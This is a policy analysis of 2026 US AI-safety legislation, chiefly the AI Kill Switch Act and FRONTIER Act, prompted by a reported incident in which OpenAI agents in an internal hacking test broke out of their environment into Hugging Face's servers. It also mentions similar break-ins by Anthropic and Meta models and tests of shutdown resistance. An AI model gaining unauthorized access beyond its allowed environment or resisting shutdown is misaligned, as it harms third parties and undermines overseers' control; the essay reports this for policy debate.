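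Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and "civil society advocates" with improving the act, but named none of them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Of the six sponsors quoted there, only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned that week's break-in, which she used to argue that companies should have to disclose such incidents.

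| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Text before OpenAI's disclosure | Draft of 13 July | Public draft of 4 June |
| Main duties | Keep the ability to slow or stop a system; report incidents within 15 days | Publish information on models, plan for severe risks, report incidents, undergo outside audits |
| Who could order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
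| Largest fine for defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | Civil or criminal penalties |
| State AI laws | Left alone | Overrides some of them |
| Main House committee | Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce |

### Whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered the break-in

Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted in November that the bill may not apply to the break-in because of how it defines a covered company and a covered incident.

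The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company must also have used more than $100 million of computing power to develop the system. OpenAI's main products surely meet these tests, but the break-in involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released and that had earned nothing. Even a model released in 2026 might not be covered at first, because it had no revenue in 2025. That would depend on whether a court applied the revenue test to each model or to all of a company's large systems together.

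The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI said the break-in occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the break-in still happened during "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

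The secretary of homeland security could fix only part of this. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule, so officials might be able to cover unreleased models. It does not let the secretary change the definition of an incident.

The exemption for testing is sensible because developers deliberately check whether a model will resist a shutdown, and they would have a reason to check less often if every bad result could lead to a federal order. The drafters probably had such tests in mind, not one that spilled into another company's computers. But by August Lieu was arguing for the bill by citing similar break-ins by Anthropic and Meta models that had also happened during cybersecurity testing, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

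One more sentence in the definition could close most of the gap:

> An occurrence is not part of structured testing once a covered technology gains unauthorized access to a computer or network outside the environment the developer set aside for the test.

This would not apply to failed tests inside a laboratory. The sponsors would also need to cover systems that a developer uses only internally.

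The FRONTIER Act goes further. Its emergency orders could restrict a developer's "internal use" of a model as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the secretary of commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft defined that as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If the bill kept that definition, the July break-in alone would probably not have justified an order. A duty to report incidents would have been more relevant.

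### The stalemate in September

The White House at first only monitored the situation. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. In early August the White House met AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities. The White House did not publish the details, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right signed a letter asking for them.

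Alarm rose again in September, this time because of people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass a safety law.

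Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House then had one week left before a six-week recess, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI that week.

Senators had several bills but did not agree on which to pass. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their programme for federal testing of AI systems, and wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass, without a vote, a milder bill for a kill switch that companies would control. A single objection could block this. Kennedy said in *Congress’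 AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

The bill with the most powerful sponsors came from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People who knew about their talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. Aides said the text built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Even so, Thune wasn't sure it would gain any support, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks.

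The FRONTIER Act still faced the opposition that its June draft had provoked. More than 130 civil society groups had asked congressional leaders to reject the draft because it would override state laws, according to Common Dreams (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Weeks before the break-in, Lieu, who sponsored the other bill, and the other chairs of a House commission on AI had said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The break-in did not settle the disagreement between the two bills' sponsors.

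On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, but it gave Johnson and others who preferred self-regulation a specific agreement to cite when advocates asked for a law.

By then, California Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed one law on independent organisations that assess advanced models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Legislators had presumably started on both before July, so the laws are better evidence for steady work in a state than for a quick response to an incident.

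### New majorities and an old president

After the elections of 3 November, Democrats will take control of the agenda in Congress from January 2027, but the same president can still veto bills. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the new House, and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supports an AI bill, its sponsors will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

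In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results combine fears about AI with complaints about electricity and land, so they don't show how many people voted for a safety law.

Presidents can't veto a committee chair's hearings or demands for documents, and National Law Review (2026) expects both to come before any legislation. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies don't have to comply, but the Democrats who asked will soon be able to issue subpoenas.

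Advocates can help right away by giving legislators questions to ask AI companies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask the companies under oath which models they are training and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety results. A list of ten good questions takes much less time to write than a bill, and the answers may show what the next bill should cover. Wiblin also suggests using a must-pass bill to fund the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

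Members disagree about who should do the questioning. Lieu and Representative Bill Foster have pushed for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it because it would take subjects away from their committees. A small group should stay out of this dispute, since the group will need help from whoever wins.

The elections most clearly affected the dispute over state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. She had not published the full text by 26 November. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version answers the main objection from Democrats and advocates, but the bill could lose some of the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

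Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which puts him in the leadership of the new majority. But Republicans run both chambers until January, and on 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it lapses, he will have to reintroduce it, which would be a good time to correct the exemption for testing. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

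### A faster route for chip controls

In November a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia drew attention to how the government polices AI chip sales to China. Members of both parties responded by trying to attach export restrictions to the annual defence bill. They could take wording from four existing bills, and both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December, so it could still drop the restrictions.

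The Kill Switch Act also had a finished text and a sponsor from each party, but it lacked a place in a must-pass bill and the support of Speaker Johnson. Advocates couldn't easily have changed Johnson's mind, but they could have prepared something smaller for the defence bill. For example, a one-paragraph clause could have required any AI developer that sells to the Pentagon to report break-ins by its own systems, including systems in testing. Although it would have covered only some developers, committee leaders might have found it easier to accept than a new power to shut systems down.

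### What the early work changed

Preparation made the response faster. Lieu and Moran introduced a 15-page bill with outside endorsements two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which they could hardly have done without a text in mid-July. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents, seven weeks after the disclosure. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect of preparation, because Lieu and Moran may already have planned to introduce their bill that week, though the break-in certainly gave them publicity.

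Most of what legislators discussed also came from earlier work. Warner had proposed testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's disclosure, and afterwards cited the break-in as proof that the testing was needed. The FRONTIER Act and the Thune bill were both based on older texts. This fits Chatham House's observation that crises tend to put existing mechanisms into effect rather than create new ones. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* makes the stronger claim that existing proposals and relationships almost entirely determine what legislation contains after a crisis. Congress had not yet passed a law that could test this claim.

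Advocates had prepared a good deal in 2026, but more than four months after the incident they had no federal law. *Best practices already exist*, an essay that defends advocacy, argues that "a crisis only converts if the ground is prepared". That may still be right, because preparation could be necessary but not sufficient. A different draft might have avoided the dispute over state laws, but it could not have changed Trump's opinion or the date of the election.

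It is also too early to call the response a failure. Congress took 15 months to pass a cyber-incident reporting law after the SolarWinds hack. The July break-in has brought AI safety bills many more sponsors and much more news coverage than they had in the spring. It is uncertain whether that interest will last until a bill comes to a vote.

Wiblin thinks the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but that overcoming a veto will take another event at least as shocking. He expects that legislators who know little about AI would then join the debate, the public would want a simple message, and restricting AI companies might become popular in itself. The bills of 2026 are mostly designed to interfere with companies as little as possible. If he is right, a group should prepare both a strict and a modest version of its proposal, with the same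 definitions in each so that aides can compare them quickly.

### Mistakes under pressure

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act claimed more for it than its text supports. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page for constituents phoning their representatives, with content from ControlAI, tells callers that the bill would require testing before deployment. The text posted by Lieu's office contains no such rule, and a constituent who repeats the claim to an aide who has read the bill will make the campaign look careless. Lieu's announcement lists "AI and National Security Lead" as a supporting organisation, though this is apparently the job title of someone at the Future of Life Institute. Even when a campaign is rushed, someone who didn't write a document should read it before it goes out.

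Saying that the AI "went rogue" has a similar weakness. OpenAI had prompted its models to hack and deliberately left safeguards off, so a sceptic can reply that the models did roughly what the company asked. It is more accurate to say that a company ran a hacking test, switched off safeguards and failed to keep the test inside its own systems. A security official will recognise that failure without needing a theory about AI goals, and a rule on containment would address it directly.

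Advocacy groups should not treat people who have been harmed as campaign material. A group should contact an organisation that has been attacked before using its name in a letter to Congress. If patients or workers were hurt, they and their families should decide whether to speak in public, and the group should keep its fundraising appeals separate from news of their injuries. Some victims may want compensation or privacy rather than a new law on AI, so the group should ask them what they want before it promises a committee a witness.

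A procedure written before an emergency can cause trouble if nobody checks it against the facts. Lieu has a good point that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He gave as a reason for his bill the Commerce Department's use of an export rule in June to force two Anthropic models offline. But applying each definition in the Kill Switch Act to OpenAI's announcement would have taken only an afternoon, and it would have exposed the problem with testing. The sponsors could then have fixed it or made a narrower claim for the bill.

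After an incident, a group may also be tempted to push an unrelated proposal, as supporters of regime change in Iraq were after the attacks of September 2001. Some people in AI policy expect a wave of AI-assisted hacking to bring calls to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI owned and ran the agents involved. A group that wants the ban for other reasons should argue for it separately.
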